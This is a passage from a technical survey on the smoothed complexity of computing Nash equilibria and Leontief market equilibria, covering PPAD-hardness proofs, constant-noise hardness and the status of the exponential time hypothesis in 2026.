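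z·Ay ≤ z·A'y + sigma ≤ x·A'y + sigma ≤ x·Ay + 2·sigma.

The middle step holds because x is a best response in the noisy game. The same argument works for the column player.

In matching pennies with its original payoffs of 1 and −1, suppose that noise changes the row player's two payoffs for matching coins to 1.1 and 0.9, so sigma is 0.1. The column player must now make the row player indifferent between heads and tails. If the column player shows heads with probability q, this requires

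1.1·q − (1 − q) = −q + 0.9·(1 − q),

which gives q = 0.475. The column player's own payoffs haven't changed, so the row player still tosses a fair coin. In the original game, the row player would earn 0.525 − 0.475 = 0.05 by always showing tails, instead of 0 with the fair coin. The column player cannot gain anything. The noisy equilibrium is thus a 0.05-approximate equilibrium of the original game, well within the bound of 0.2.

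The bound can be exact. If one row has a payoff of 0.3 against every column and the other has 0.5, noise of size 0.1 can raise the first and lower the second until both are 0.4. The first row is then an equilibrium strategy in the noisy game, although its payoff in the original game is 0.2 lower than the second row's.

When payoffs have a fixed scale, an exact equilibrium of the noisy game is always a good approximate equilibrium of the original game, whereas the optimum of a noisy linear program may be a poor answer to the original program. The noisy game's equilibrium may still be far from any exact equilibrium of the original, since the lemma limits only what a player can gain by deviating.

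### From a smoothed algorithm to an approximation scheme

Spielman and Teng had pointed out informally that this turns any fast smoothed algorithm into a fast approximation algorithm, and Chen and colleagues wrote out the proof. Suppose an algorithm's smoothed complexity is at most c·n^k·sigma^-m, for some constants c, k and m. To find an epsilon-approximate equilibrium of a given game, one can proceed as follows:

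1. Add independent uniform noise between −epsilon/2 and epsilon/2 to every payoff.
2. Run the algorithm on the noisy game, but stop it after twice the time that the smoothed bound allows for sigma = epsilon/2.
3. If it has found an equilibrium, output it. Otherwise, start again with fresh noise.

The smoothed bound holds for every base instance, including the given game, so the expected time of an unlimited run is at most the bound. By Markov's inequality, such a run takes at least twice the bound with probability at most 1/2, so each round succeeds with probability at least 1/2. By the lemma, any output is an epsilon-approximate equilibrium, so the procedure never gives a false answer, as RP requires. Chen and colleagues bound only the expected time of a single run, and the time limit converts their bound into an RP guarantee.

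If the smoothed bound were n^2/sigma steps, for example, a game with 100 actions and an epsilon of 0.01 would need a sigma of 0.005 and at most 4 million steps per round. In general, the time is polynomial in n and 1/epsilon, which makes the algorithm a randomised fully polynomial-time approximation scheme.

Gaussian errors are unbounded, but the largest of the 2n^2 errors is only of order sigma·√(log n). With 100 actions there are 20,000 errors, and the largest is typically about 4·sigma. The same conclusion therefore holds with a slightly smaller sigma.

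The conjecture therefore depended on whether approximate equilibria are easy to find. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta had given an algorithm that finds them in time n^O(log n/epsilon^2), which for a fixed epsilon grows only a little faster than a polynomial. But this bound becomes exponential when epsilon shrinks as the game grows, for example like 1/n.

### Why approximate equilibria are hard to find

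Chen, Deng and Teng proved that, for every constant c > 0, finding an n^-c-approximate equilibrium of a bimatrix game is PPAD-complete. They started from a fixed-point problem already known to be PPAD-complete and built a game whose equilibrium probabilities encode a solution to it.

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou had done this for four players, and Chen and Deng for two, but their games required extreme precision. Both proofs began with a fixed-point problem on a grid in two or three dimensions. If a two-dimensional grid has 2^60 points, each side has 2^30, about a billion. To single out one position along a side, the game has to control a probability to a relative accuracy of about a billionth. Chen, Deng and Teng explain in *Computing Nash Equilibria* that the required epsilon shrinks geometrically with the number of binary digits in a coordinate. The earlier proofs therefore covered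 only exponentially small values of epsilon, such as 2^-n.

They avoided this by using many dimensions and few points per side. A grid with 8 points per side in 20 dimensions also has 2^60 points, but each coordinate needs only three binary digits. Larger problems use more dimensions, while the number of digits per coordinate stays the same.

In the grid problem, a circuit gives every point of a d-dimensional grid one of d + 1 colours. Each of the first d colours represents a push in the positive direction along one axis, and the last colour, red, represents a push backwards along all axes. On the boundary, the colours follow fixed rules that push inwards. The task is to find d + 1 points in a single unit cell that together have all the colours, so that their pushes cancel. Such a set is a discrete version of a fixed point, and one always exists. In one dimension, this means that if a row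 of points starts with blue and ends with red, two neighbours somewhere must have different colours.

Chen and colleagues folded a two-dimensional grid on which the problem was already known to be hard, to show that it stays hard with only 8 points per side. They bent a long side into three parallel runs through a new dimension and coloured the gaps so that any cell with all the colours can be traced back to such a cell in the original grid. Each fold roughly halves the long side and adds a short one, so a side with 2^30 points needs about 30 folds.

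**A circuit with a loop.** The next step replaces the grid with a network of K nodes, each holding a number between 0 and 1/K. Gates connect the nodes and impose relations such as "this value is the sum of those two". The connections may form loops, unlike those in an ordinary circuit, so the values must be consistent with one another. Some nodes hold the coordinates of a point. Gates read the three binary digits of each coordinate, compute the colour of the grid point, add the corresponding push and feed the result back as the coordinates. Apart from a complication at the boundary, the values can be consistent only if the push is almost zero.

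The gates that read digits are unreliable when a coordinate lies almost exactly between two grid points. The network therefore samples d^3 points along a short diagonal line, which is 8,000 points in 20 dimensions, and averages their pushes. Checking every corner of the surrounding cell would be impractical, because a cell in 20 dimensions has about a million corners. Each coordinate crosses a border at most once along the line, so at most 20 samples are unreliable. If the reliable samples lacked one of the colours, their pushes would be out of balance by the equivalent of at least 133 samples, more than the 20 unreliable ones could correct. The reliable samples therefore include all 21 colours, and they all belong to one cell because the line is short and every coordinate only increases along it.

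The last step turns the network into a game. Each player has 2K actions, grouped into K pairs, one for each node. If both players choose the same pair, the row player wins a large amount, 2K^3, from the column player. This is a larger version of matching pennies, so in equilibrium each player chooses every pair with probability 1/K. Each player can divide this probability freely between the pair's two actions, and a node's value is the probability that the row player gives to the first action of its pair.

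Small extra payoffs of at most 1 then force the values to obey the gates. They change each pair's total probability by at most 1/K^3. Take a gate that requires node v to be the sum of nodes u and w. It adds the following payoffs:

- The column player gets 1 for choosing the first column of v's pair when the row player chooses the first action of u or of w.
- The column player gets 1 for choosing the second column of v's pair when the row player chooses the first action of v.
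- The row player gets 1 for matching the column player's choice within v's pair.

Let K = 10, so that values lie between 0 and 0.1, and let u = 0.03 and w = 0.04. If v were 0.05, the column player would earn an extra 0.07 from the first column and only 0.05 from the second, so they would stop using the second. The row player would then move all of the pair's probability to the first action, which would raise v to about 0.1. If v were 0.09, the column player would use only the second column, the row player would move the pair's probability to the second action, and v would fall to 0. In equilibrium, v must therefore be within 0.001 of u + w = 0.07, where the column player is indifferent. Chen and colleagues built similar payoffs for subtraction, comparison and logic.

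This argument assumes that the players never use an action that is clearly worse than another, but an approximate equilibrium allows them to do so with small probability. To fix this, one starts with an epsilon^2/8-approximate equilibrium, removes every action whose payoff is at least epsilon/2 below the best, and spreads the removed probability over the remaining actions. Each remaining action's payoff is then within epsilon of the best.

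With N = 2K actions per player and payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the construction works for an epsilon of 2/N^12. For 1,000 actions this is 2 × 10^-36, which is far larger than 2^-N, about 10^-301.

Chen and colleagues reduce the exponent from 12 to any smaller positive number by adding useless actions. They first adjust the game so that some original action always earns at least 1/N against any original strategy of the opponent, while the new actions earn nothing, so the players almost never use the new actions. The required epsilon hardly changes, but it is now large compared with 1 over the number of actions.

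The theorem also implies that computing only the first 2·log2 n binary digits of the probabilities in an exact equilibrium is as hard as computing an equilibrium exactly, because rounding every probability to P binary digits and rescaling gives a 3n·2^-P-approximate equilibrium. For a game with 1,000 actions, 2·log2 n is about 20 digits.

### What the theorem means for smoothed algorithms

Suppose some algorithm solved bimatrix games in smoothed polynomial time. One could then translate any problem in PPAD into a game, add noise of size 1/(2n) and run the algorithm. The result would be a 1/n-approximate equilibrium, which translates back into a solution of the original problem. Every problem in PPAD would therefore be in RP.

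The conclusion applies to every algorithm, under both uniform and Gaussian noise. In particular, the Lemke–Howson algorithm does not have polynomial smoothed complexity unless PPAD is contained in RP. The same lemma applies to zero-sum games without contradiction, because linear programming finds their equilibria in polynomial time. In general games, a fast algorithm for the noisy game would also solve the hard game to which the noise was added.

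Noise shortens the simplex method's long path on the Klee–Minty cube, but it does not make a hard game easier to solve. Any equilibrium of any game close enough to the hard game still gives a solution to the hard problem that game encodes.

The result depends on an unproved assumption about PPAD, and the evidence for that assumption is indirect. Later work extended the 1989 lower bound on function evaluations to randomised and quantum algorithms. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for Lemke–Howson without the PPAD assumption. Proving this would require a game on which the algorithm is slow even after noise is added, but Savani and von Stengel's lower bound is for exact payoffs. It was also open whether Lemke–Howson takes polynomial time on average on random games.

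The games in the proof are very large. The number of nodes K is at least the sixth power of the size of the circuit that colours the grid. A circuit of size 1,000 therefore needs at least 10^18 nodes and twice as many actions per player, before any useless actions are added. The theorem is about how the difficulty grows with the size of the game, and it does not provide a hard game small enough that anyone would try to solve it. Chen and colleagues caution that games in practice may have structure, apart from any noise in their payoffs, that makes them easier.

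The argument also needs noise that shrinks as the game grows, though it may shrink as slowly as n^-0.01. It can't show PPAD-hardness for noise of constant size, because Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's algorithm finds approximate equilibria too quickly in that case. Chen and colleagues conjectured that constant noise makes games easy, but in 2020 Boodaghians and colleagues proved that they remain hard, using an argument that does not go through approximation. For noise that shrinks polynomially, the method carried over directly to other equilibrium problems, including finding prices in some markets.

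## Two-player games under constant noise: Boodaghians, Brakensiek, Hopkins and Rubinstein

Chen, Deng and Teng's argument covers only noise that shrinks as the game grows. With constant noise, the approximation lemma gives an approximate equilibrium of constant accuracy, and Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's algorithm finds such equilibria in far less than exponential time.

### Approximate equilibria from small samples

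Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's algorithm of 2003 rests on a sampling argument. Let payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and let (x, y) be an equilibrium in which the row player earns v. Draw k actions at random according to y, and let y' be the strategy that plays each of the k draws with probability 1/k. A row's payoff against y' is the average of k independent numbers, each with an expectation equal to the row's payoff against y. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average misses this expectation by more than epsilon/2 with probability at most 2·exp(−k·epsilon^2/2). Sampling from x in the same way gives x'. There are 2n such averages, one for each row and column, so if

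k > 2·ln(4n)/epsilon^2,

there is a positive probability that none of them misses by more than epsilon/2.

Every row in the support of x' is also in the support of x, so it earns v against y and at least v − epsilon/2 against y', while no row earns more than v + epsilon/2 against y'. The row player can therefore gain at most epsilon by deviating, and the same holds for the column player. So every game has an epsilon-approximate equilibrium in which each player mixes evenly over a list of k actions, possibly with repeats, and the algorithm finds one by trying all pairs of such lists.

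With a million actions and an epsilon of 0.2, k is 761. There are at most 10^9,132 pairs of lists, compared with about 10^602,060 pairs of supports. The running time is quasi-polynomial because, for a fixed epsilon, its exponent grows only like log n. Polynomial-time algorithms are less accurate, and Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, put their best guarantee for two players at an epsilon of about 0.31.

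### Rubinstein's lower bound

The sampling algorithm makes it unlikely that finding an equilibrium to constant accuracy is PPAD-hard. If someone reduced End-of-Line to this problem in polynomial time, the algorithm would solve End-of-Line in quasi-polynomial time. In *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015), Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proposed a hypothesis that rules this out, the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD. Under this hypothesis, solving an End-of-Line instance whose two circuits have combined size m takes time 2^Ω̃(m), meaning at least 2^(m/(log m)^k) for some constant k.

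Under this hypothesis, Rubinstein (2016) proved in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* that for some constant epsilon, finding an epsilon-approximate equilibrium takes time n^((log n)^(1−o(1))). The o(1) term tends to 0 as n grows, so this bound nearly matches the running time of the sampling algorithm.

A method called birthday repetition shows where an exponent like log n comes from. It starts with a hard problem that has m variables and about m constraints, each linking two variables. In the game, each player names a block of √m variables and a value for each, and the payoffs depend on the constraints that link the two blocks. Two random blocks contain m of the m^2 possible pairs of variables, so about one constraint links them on average. Each player has n actions, where n is roughly 2^√m. If m is 400, n is about a million, and the 2^400 steps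 needed to solve the original problem equal n^20, where 20 is log2 n.

The method works only if every wrong assignment violates a constant fraction of the constraints, because otherwise a wrong assignment may lower the players' payoffs by less than epsilon. The PCP theorem (on probabilistically checkable proofs) guarantees this for NP-complete problems, but PPAD had no such theorem in 2016. According to a summary Rubinstein published in 2017 under the same title, the proof avoids birthday repetition and instead uses error-correcting codes and other tools from PCP research.

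The approximation lemma extends this bound to noisy games. If the hypothesis holds, a smoothed algorithm needs at least quasi-polynomial time for some constant sigma. The known algorithms for exact equilibria take exponential time, which left a large gap. Sampling does not close it, because sampling yields an approximate equilibrium of the noisy game and a smoothed algorithm must return an exact one.

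### The theorem for constant noise

Boodaghians and colleagues proved that there is a constant sigma for which the problem stays PPAD-hard under randomised reductions, whatever the distribution of the errors on the interval from −sigma to sigma. The errors must be independent and identically distributed, but they need not be symmetric. An algorithm that solves bimatrix games in smoothed polynomial time would therefore place PPAD in RP even if it worked only at this one noise size. (If no fast randomised algorithm can sample the errors, the conclusion needs a slightly stronger assumption.)

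The problem stays hard even if an algorithm only has to succeed with a probability that tends to 0 as the game grows. It also stays hard if the noisy payoffs are rounded to a number of digits proportional to log n, and if the algorithm only has to find an n^-c-approximate equilibrium of the noisy game, for a suitable c, so the hardness does not come from having to output long numbers.

### Hiding a hard game in a much larger one

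The reduction starts from a game (P, Q) with b actions per player and payoffs between −1 and 1. Chen, Deng and Teng's theorem makes it PPAD-hard to find a b^-19-approximate equilibrium of such games. The new game has n = b^100 actions per player, in b blocks of n/b = n^0.99 actions each. With the noise included, its payoffs are

A = P⊗J + Z0 + Z1 + N_A

B = Q⊗J − Z0 − Z1 + N_B.

The matrix P⊗J repeats every entry of P, so any row of block i against any column of block j gives the payoff P(i,j). Each entry of Z0 is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each entry of Z1 is uniform between −1 and 1. Z0 and Z1 together form a random zero-sum game, since the column player loses whatever the row player gains from them. N_A and N_B are the noise. The other terms form the base instance, and dividing them by 3 keeps its payoffs between −1 and 1. The reduction is randomised because it draws Z0 and Z1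 at random.

Adding up the probabilities within each block turns an equilibrium of this game into a strategy pair for (P, Q). For example, in matching pennies with three copies of each action, probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 on the copies of heads and 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 on the copies of tails become 0.5 each for heads and tails.

Repetition helps because the errors average out and the repeated payoffs do not. If both players mix evenly over 10,000 copies, their payoff averages 10^8 independent errors, and the result is typically 10,000 times smaller than a single error. That calculation assumes that the players choose their copies before the errors are known. In an equilibrium, the row player favours the copies whose errors turned out well. Against a column player who mixes evenly over k columns, a row's average error is about sigma/√k, and choosing the luckiest of n rows multiplies this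 by about √(log n). Boodaghians and colleagues proved that no strategies do much better. For a matrix N of independent errors with mean 0 and size at most 1, it is very likely that all mixed strategies x and y satisfy

|x·Ny| ≤ C·√(log n)·(‖x‖ + ‖y‖)

for some constant C. Here ‖x‖ is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. It equals 1 if x plays a single action and 1/√k if x mixes evenly over k actions.

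Without Z0 and Z1, the players would not have to spread their play over many copies. They could settle on a few copies whose errors happen to suit both, as in most fully random games, and a search through small supports would quickly find such an equilibrium.

Random zero-sum games rarely have equilibria of this kind, because a pair of actions that is unusually good for one player is unusually bad for the other. In a 10×10 zero-sum game, a pair of actions is an equilibrium only if the row player's payoff is the largest in its column and the smallest in its row. For independent continuous payoffs, each of the 100 pairs has probability 9!·9!/19!, or 1 in 923,780, of meeting this condition. The expected number of such equilibria is therefore about 1/9,238, whereas it is 1 in a game where the two players' payoffs are also independent of each other.

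### From a well-spread equilibrium back to the hard game

The main technical step of the proof is to show that, with probability at least 1 − 20·n^-3, every equilibrium (x, y) of the noisy game satisfies ‖x‖ ≤ n^-0.2 and ‖y‖ ≤ n^-0.2. This means each strategy is at least as spread out as an even mixture over n^0.4 actions, and the rest of the proof follows quickly from it.

Suppose that the recovered pair is not a b^-19-approximate equilibrium of (P, Q). Then one player, say the row player, could gain more than b^-19 = n^-0.19 by switching to some action i. In the large game, the row player can copy this switch by mixing evenly over block i, which raises the repeated payoffs by more than n^-0.19. By the inequality above, Z0, Z1 and the noise together contribute at most about √(log n)·n^-0.2 to the payoff, both before and after the switch. For large n this is too small to cancel the gain,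 so the row player also gains in the large game, which contradicts (x, y) being an equilibrium. The recovered pair is therefore a b^-19-approximate equilibrium with probability at least 1 − n^-2.

The reduction needs Chen, Deng and Teng's theorem. Averaging shrinks the noise only to a power of 1/n, so a reduction from exact equilibria, or from exponentially small epsilon, would fail.

### Why every equilibrium uses many actions

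The proof of the norm bound uses the fact that, with probability at least 1 − n^-3, the two players' supports in every equilibrium have the same size, and this size exceeds n^0.96.

To see why, consider whether a small set S of the row player's actions and a small set T of the column player's actions can be the supports of an equilibrium (x, y). The equal-earnings conditions determine x and y using only the payoffs where a row of S meets a column of T. The payoffs of all other rows against T, and of all other columns against S, are still random and independent of x and y.

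In an equilibrium, no row i earns more than x against y, and no column j earns more than y against x. Adding the two conditions gives, for every i and j,

x·(A + B)y ≥ (payoff of row i against y) + (payoff of column j against x).

Z0 and Z1 cancel on the left, leaving only the repeated payoffs and the noise, but they do not cancel on the right. We can choose i from a block whose repeated payoff against y is at least as high as the row player's current one, and j in the same way. The inequality then fails if some such row and some such column have high enough payoffs in the zero-sum game to outweigh the noise on the left.

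How much a lucky row can gain depends on how y spreads its weight. Row i's payoff from Z0 is a sum of the column player's probabilities with random signs. If y uses only k actions, all the signs favour the row player with probability 2^-k, and the sum is then 1. If y spreads evenly over many actions, the sum can reach about √(log n)·‖y‖ with moderate luck. Boodaghians and colleagues combine the two cases into one benchmark, β(y), by sorting the actions into classes by the size of their probabilities. Classes with few actions contribute their total weight to β(y), and the others contribute √(log n) times their norm. With probability at least n^-0.01, a row outside S gains at least c·β(y) from the zero-sum game and its own noise, for a constant c. The noise on the left is at most a constant times sigma·(β(x) + β(y)). If sigma is small enough compared with c, one lucky row and one lucky column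 are enough to show that (x, y) is not an equilibrium.

A block contains n^0.99 rows, and at least nine tenths of them lie outside S. The probability that the block has no lucky row, or that the corresponding block of columns has no lucky column, is below e^(−n^0.97). There are at most n^(2·n^0.96) pairs of sets S and T to exclude. For large n this is so much smaller than e^(n^0.97) that, with high probability, none of the pairs supports an equilibrium.

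### Why no few actions carry the weight

A strategy with a large support can still be concentrated, for example if it plays one action with probability 0.99 and splits the remaining 0.01 among millions of others. The second step rules this out with an argument about equations and unknowns.

Suppose ‖y‖ is larger than n^-0.2. Call a column heavy if y plays it with probability above n^-0.85. There are fewer than n^0.85 heavy columns, and they account for at least half of ‖y‖^2. The support of x contains more than n^0.96 rows, spread over n^0.01 blocks, so some block contains at least n^0.95 of them. These rows must all have the same expected payoff against y, and the repeated payoffs contribute equally to each. Their combined payoffs from Z0, Z1 and the noise would therefore have to be equal.

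The column player can adjust fewer than n^0.85 probabilities on the heavy columns but has n^0.95 rows to equalise. Because Z1 has a continuous distribution, whatever those probabilities are, some n^0.94 of the rows earn at least n^-0.28 more from the heavy columns than another n^0.94 of them. The light columns can change the difference between the two groups' averages by only about n^-0.34, which is too little to compensate. The first group therefore earns more than the second, which is impossible in an equilibrium.

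The proof uses the random signs of Z0 in one step, to bound luck from below, and the continuous values of Z1 in another, to keep the rows apart.

All this assumes that the errors are symmetric around 0. For other distributions, Boodaghians and colleagues draw a second, independent error for each payoff from the same distribution, subtract it from the payoff, and count it as part of the base instance. The difference of the two errors is symmetric, so the theorem still holds, with sigma half as large.

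### The size of the constants

A base game with 10 actions becomes one with n = 10^100 actions, which is still too small for the proof. The count of supports requires n^0.01 to exceed 2·ln n, but at this size the two are 10 and about 460. The condition first holds at around n = 10^316, when the base game has about 1,460 actions. The lower bound on luck needs a far larger n, because its proof uses about (log2 n)/2^100 size classes, which is more than one only when n exceeds 2^(2^100).

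The noise is constant in the sense that it does not shrink as the game grows, but it is extremely small. The proof gives a value of c below 2^(−2^500), and sigma has to be smaller still. Written as a decimal, such a sigma has roughly 10^150 zeros before its first nonzero digit, so the theorem as it stands does not cover errors of 0.01. Boodaghians and colleagues chose these constants for convenience, and a more careful proof would allow a larger sigma.

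The exponents don't affect PPAD-hardness, since b^100 is a polynomial in b, but they weaken the lower bounds on running time that follow from the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD. Chen, Deng and Teng's construction turns a circuit of size m into a game with at least m^6 actions, and the blocks raise this to at least m^600. If the circuit problem requires time 2^m, the lower bound for a noisy game with n actions is therefore at best 2^(n^(1/600)). This bound eventually exceeds every quasi-polynomial, but it overtakes n^(log2 n) only when n is around 10^5,000.

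Repetition preserves the hard game so well that the proof would work even if P and Q were smaller than the zero-sum game and the noise by a polynomial factor. The noise has to be small compared with Z0 and Z1, but not compared with the hard game.

### Approximation can be easier than solving a noisy game

Spielman and Teng had asked in their 2006 survey how smoothed complexity relates to hardness of approximation. Boodaghians and colleagues describe three situations in which a hard instance can find itself, depending on the instances within distance sigma of it:

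- Almost all of them are easy, so noise removes the difficulty.
- A small fraction of them are easy, so noise almost always leads to another hard instance.
- No efficient algorithm can find any of them together with a solution to it. This is hardness of approximation.

Chen, Deng and Teng's games, with noise that shrinks polynomially, satisfy the last condition. Games under constant noise do not, at least against quasi-polynomial algorithms. Sampling finds a pair of strategies (x', y') in which every action a player uses earns within epsilon of the best. Adding a bonus of at most epsilon to each row that x' uses, and to each column that y' uses, makes all these actions best responses, so the pair is an exact equilibrium of a game within epsilon of the original. But the algorithm chose this nearby game itself, whereas a smoothed algorithm has to solve whichever one the noise produces.

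Even the hardest games are close to games that are easy to solve. Adding the same small number to all of the row player's payoffs leaves the equilibria unchanged, and the digits of this number could encode an equilibrium. Random noise is extremely unlikely to produce such a number.

Earlier lower bounds on smoothed complexity mostly came from hardness of approximation, and for some problems smoothed complexity and approximability are closely linked. Beier and Vöcking showed that an integer linear program over the unit cube has polynomial smoothed complexity exactly when it has a pseudo-polynomial algorithm, one that is fast when the input numbers are small. Such an algorithm also gives good approximations, because one can first round the numbers to fewer digits. This link does not hold for bimatrix games with constant noise. Boodaghians and colleagues proved their lower bound without a hardness-of-approximation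 result for constant epsilon or anything like a PCP theorem.

Their result does not rule out that equilibria are easy to find in games with special structure. They cite Balcan and Braverman, who showed that this is so when the equilibria hardly move as the payoffs change slightly. The theorem implies that adding noise does not make every game stable in this sense.

### The exponential time hypothesis after October 2026

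Rubinstein's bound assumes a hypothesis modelled on a better-known one about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula made of three-variable clauses can be made true. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that 3-SAT with m variables takes time 2^(cm) for some c > 0. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI refuted this exponential time hypothesis, and Anthropic followed with its own proof. OpenAI's algorithm takes time 2^O(m·log log m/√(log m)), as Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

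The hypothesis for PPAD has not been refuted. Deng and colleagues write that the refutations "do not directly contradict" it, because its original form allows polylogarithmic savings in the exponent. The saving for 3-SAT is smaller than that, and with 2^100 variables it divides the exponent by only about 1.5, ignoring constants. Liu (2026), in *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation*, also states the hypothesis with polylogarithmic losses, and uses it to show that 1/n-approximate equilibria are hard to find in some games with n players and three strategies each.

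For problems in NP, the lower bounds did need a different hypothesis. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) replaced the false hypothesis with a weaker one from 1990, under which no algorithm for satisfiability has a running time with an exponent of m^(1−delta) for any constant delta > 0. Many of the old bounds then hold with slightly smaller exponents.

If End-of-Line took time 2^√m, Rubinstein's lower bound would be only polynomial, because the reduction produces a game with 2^√m actions. Boodaghians and colleagues point out that the constant-noise theorem holds under a weaker assumption. If End-of-Line takes time 2^(m^α) for some constant α > 0, noisy games still take time exponential in some power of n, and the hardness result needs only the assumption that PPAD is not contained in RP.

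The second result of 2026 concerns the missing PCP theorem. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein had conjectured that, for the kind of circuit with loops that Chen, Deng and Teng used, finding values for the nodes is PPAD-hard even if each gate may be off by a constant and a small constant fraction of the gates may fail altogether. According to *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), the original conjecture also asks for a quasilinear translation, which lengthens the problem by at most about a polylogarithmic factor. Birthday repetition depends on this. If a problem of size s grew to m = s^2, its running time of 2^s would be only 2^√m, and the resulting game would again get only a polynomial lower bound.

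OpenAI proved the PCP conjecture with a quasilinear translation, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the result among those available by 7 October. Rubinstein's bound did not depend on the conjecture, and Deng and colleagues state the bound in its 2016 form. The theorem matters more for newer results that assumed it. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, showed that the sampling algorithm's exponent of log n/epsilon^2 is essentially the best possible even when epsilon shrinks as the game grows, provided it stays well above 1/√n. That proof assumed both the PCP conjecture and the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, and only the hypothesis is still unproved. Under the same hypothesis, Deng and colleagues extended Rubinstein's bound to every constant epsilon below 1 in games with enough players, and the number of players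 need not grow with the number of actions.

There is now also cryptographic evidence that PPAD is hard. Bitansky and colleagues showed in *PPAD is as Hard as LWE and Iterated Squaring* (2022) that PPAD contains hard problems if two tasks from cryptography are hard. One is learning with errors, or solving linear equations whose right-hand sides carry small random errors, and the other is squaring a number many times modulo a composite number. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) extends the cryptographic evidence to finding fixed points of order-preserving functions, a problem that is also in PPAD. It cites another 2026 paper that bases the hardness of PPAD on a third cryptographic task, the short integer solution problem.

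## Leontief markets: Huang and Teng

Prices are in equilibrium when every trader can buy the best bundle of goods their income allows and no good runs short. Economists need to compute such prices to predict how a market will develop. In *On the Approximation and Smoothed Complexity of Leontief Market Equilibria*, Huang and Teng extended Chen, Deng and Teng's theorem to Leontief markets, in which each trader wants goods in fixed proportions. They proved that no algorithm finds equilibria of these markets in smoothed polynomial time unless PPAD is contained in RP.

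### Prices and utilities

A Leontief economy has m goods, n traders and two matrices. The entry e(i,j) of the endowment matrix E is the amount of good i that trader j owns at the start, in units that make the total supply of each good 1. The entry d(i,j) of the demand matrix D gives the proportions in which trader j wants the goods. A trader who ends up with the amounts x(i,j) has the utility

u_j = min over i of x(i,j)/d(i,j),

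where only goods with d(i,j) > 0 count. A baker who needs three kilos of flour for every kilo of butter has a utility of 1 with three kilos of flour and one of butter, and still 1 with six kilos of flour and one of butter.

Given a price vector p, trader j sells everything for an income of e_j·p, where e_j is column j of E, and spends it on the best affordable bundle. Anything beyond the fixed proportions is wasted, so this bundle is a multiple u_j of d_j, column j of D. It costs u_j·(d_j·p), and the trader spends the whole income, so

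u_j = (e_j·p)/(d_j·p).

The traders' total demand for good i is the sum of d(i,j)·u_j over all j. The prices are therefore an equilibrium exactly when

Du ≤ 1 for every good.

In an epsilon-approximate equilibrium, every utility is within a factor of 1 ± epsilon of the value its formula gives, and demand for each good is at most 1 + epsilon.

Unlike games, Leontief economies need not have an equilibrium. Codenotti, Saberi and colleagues give an example in *Leontief Economies Encode Nonzero Sum Two-Player Games* with three traders, where trader 1 owns one unit of good 1, trader 2 one unit of good 2, and trader 3 one unit of good 3. Trader 1 wants only good 1, trader 2 wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts, and trader 3 wants two units of good 2 for each unit of good 3. Good 1 can't be free, because trader 1 would then want an unlimited amount, so trader 1 buys back the whole unit. Trader 2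 would buy some of good 1 with any income, but none is left, so trader 2 must have no income and good 2 must be free. If good 3 has a positive price, trader 3 buys it back and wants two units of good 2, but there is only one. If good 3 is free, trader 3 wants unlimited amounts of both.

Codenotti and colleagues proved that deciding whether a Leontief economy has an equilibrium is NP-hard. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists the problem as exactly as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution. Even when an equilibrium exists, its prices can be irrational. Garg and Mehta showed in *Leontief Exchange Markets Can Solve Multivariate Polynomial Equations* (2014) that finding an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as finding an exact fixed point of any function built from arithmetic operations and maxima.

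### From a game to a market

Codenotti and colleagues also found a family of Leontief economies that always have an equilibrium, because each one encodes a bimatrix game. Take a game with n actions per player and positive payoffs. The market has 2n goods and 2n traders, one of each for every action, and each trader owns one unit of the matching good, so E is the identity matrix. The demand matrix is

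D = [ 0, A ; B^T, 0 ],

where B^T is B with rows and columns exchanged. The trader for row action i wants only the column player's goods, in the proportions given by row i of B. The trader for column action j wants only the row player's goods, in the proportions given by column j of A.

Let x be the utilities of the row player's traders and y those of the column player's. Then Du ≤ 1 means that no row action earns more than 1 against y and no column action earns more than 1 against x. These are the constraints of the Lemke–Howson algorithm, with utilities as the weights.

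It remains to show that the players use only best responses. The traders together spend exactly what they earn, which is the value of all the goods, so a good that does not sell out must have a price of 0. Its owner then has no income and a utility of 0. An action with positive weight therefore belongs to a good that sells out, so it earns exactly 1, the most any action can earn. Dividing x and y by their sums gives a Nash equilibrium.

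In the other direction, the weights of a Nash equilibrium determine what share of each good every trader buys. The price of a trader's own good must equal the cost of the goods the trader buys, so the prices solve a system of linear equations. Codenotti and colleagues proved that, up to a common scaling factor, this system has exactly one solution with positive prices for the goods of the actions in use. Equilibria of the game and of the market therefore correspond one to one.

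Matching pennies with a payoff of 2 for winning and 1 for losing has A = [[2,1],[1,2]] and B = [[1,2],[2,1]]. If all four prices are 1, every trader has an income of 1. The bundle that gives a utility of 1 costs 1 + 2 = 3, so every trader's utility is 1/3.

| Trader | Owns | Wants | Buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row player's heads | good 1 | goods 3 and 4, in the ratio 1:2 | 1/3 of good 3, 2/3 of good 4 |
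| Row player's tails | good 2 | goods 3 and 4, in the ratio 2:1 | 2/3 of good 3, 1/3 of good 4 |
| Column player's heads | good 3 | goods 1 and 2, in the ratio 2:1 | 2/3 of good 1, 1/3 of good 2 |
| Column player's tails | good 4 | goods 1 and 2, in the ratio 1:2 | 1/3 of good 1, 2/3 of good 2 |

Each good sells out, so these prices are an equilibrium. The utilities are x = y = (1/3, 1/3). Dividing each vector by the sum of its entries, 2/3, gives (1/2, 1/2), the strategy both players use in the game's only equilibrium.

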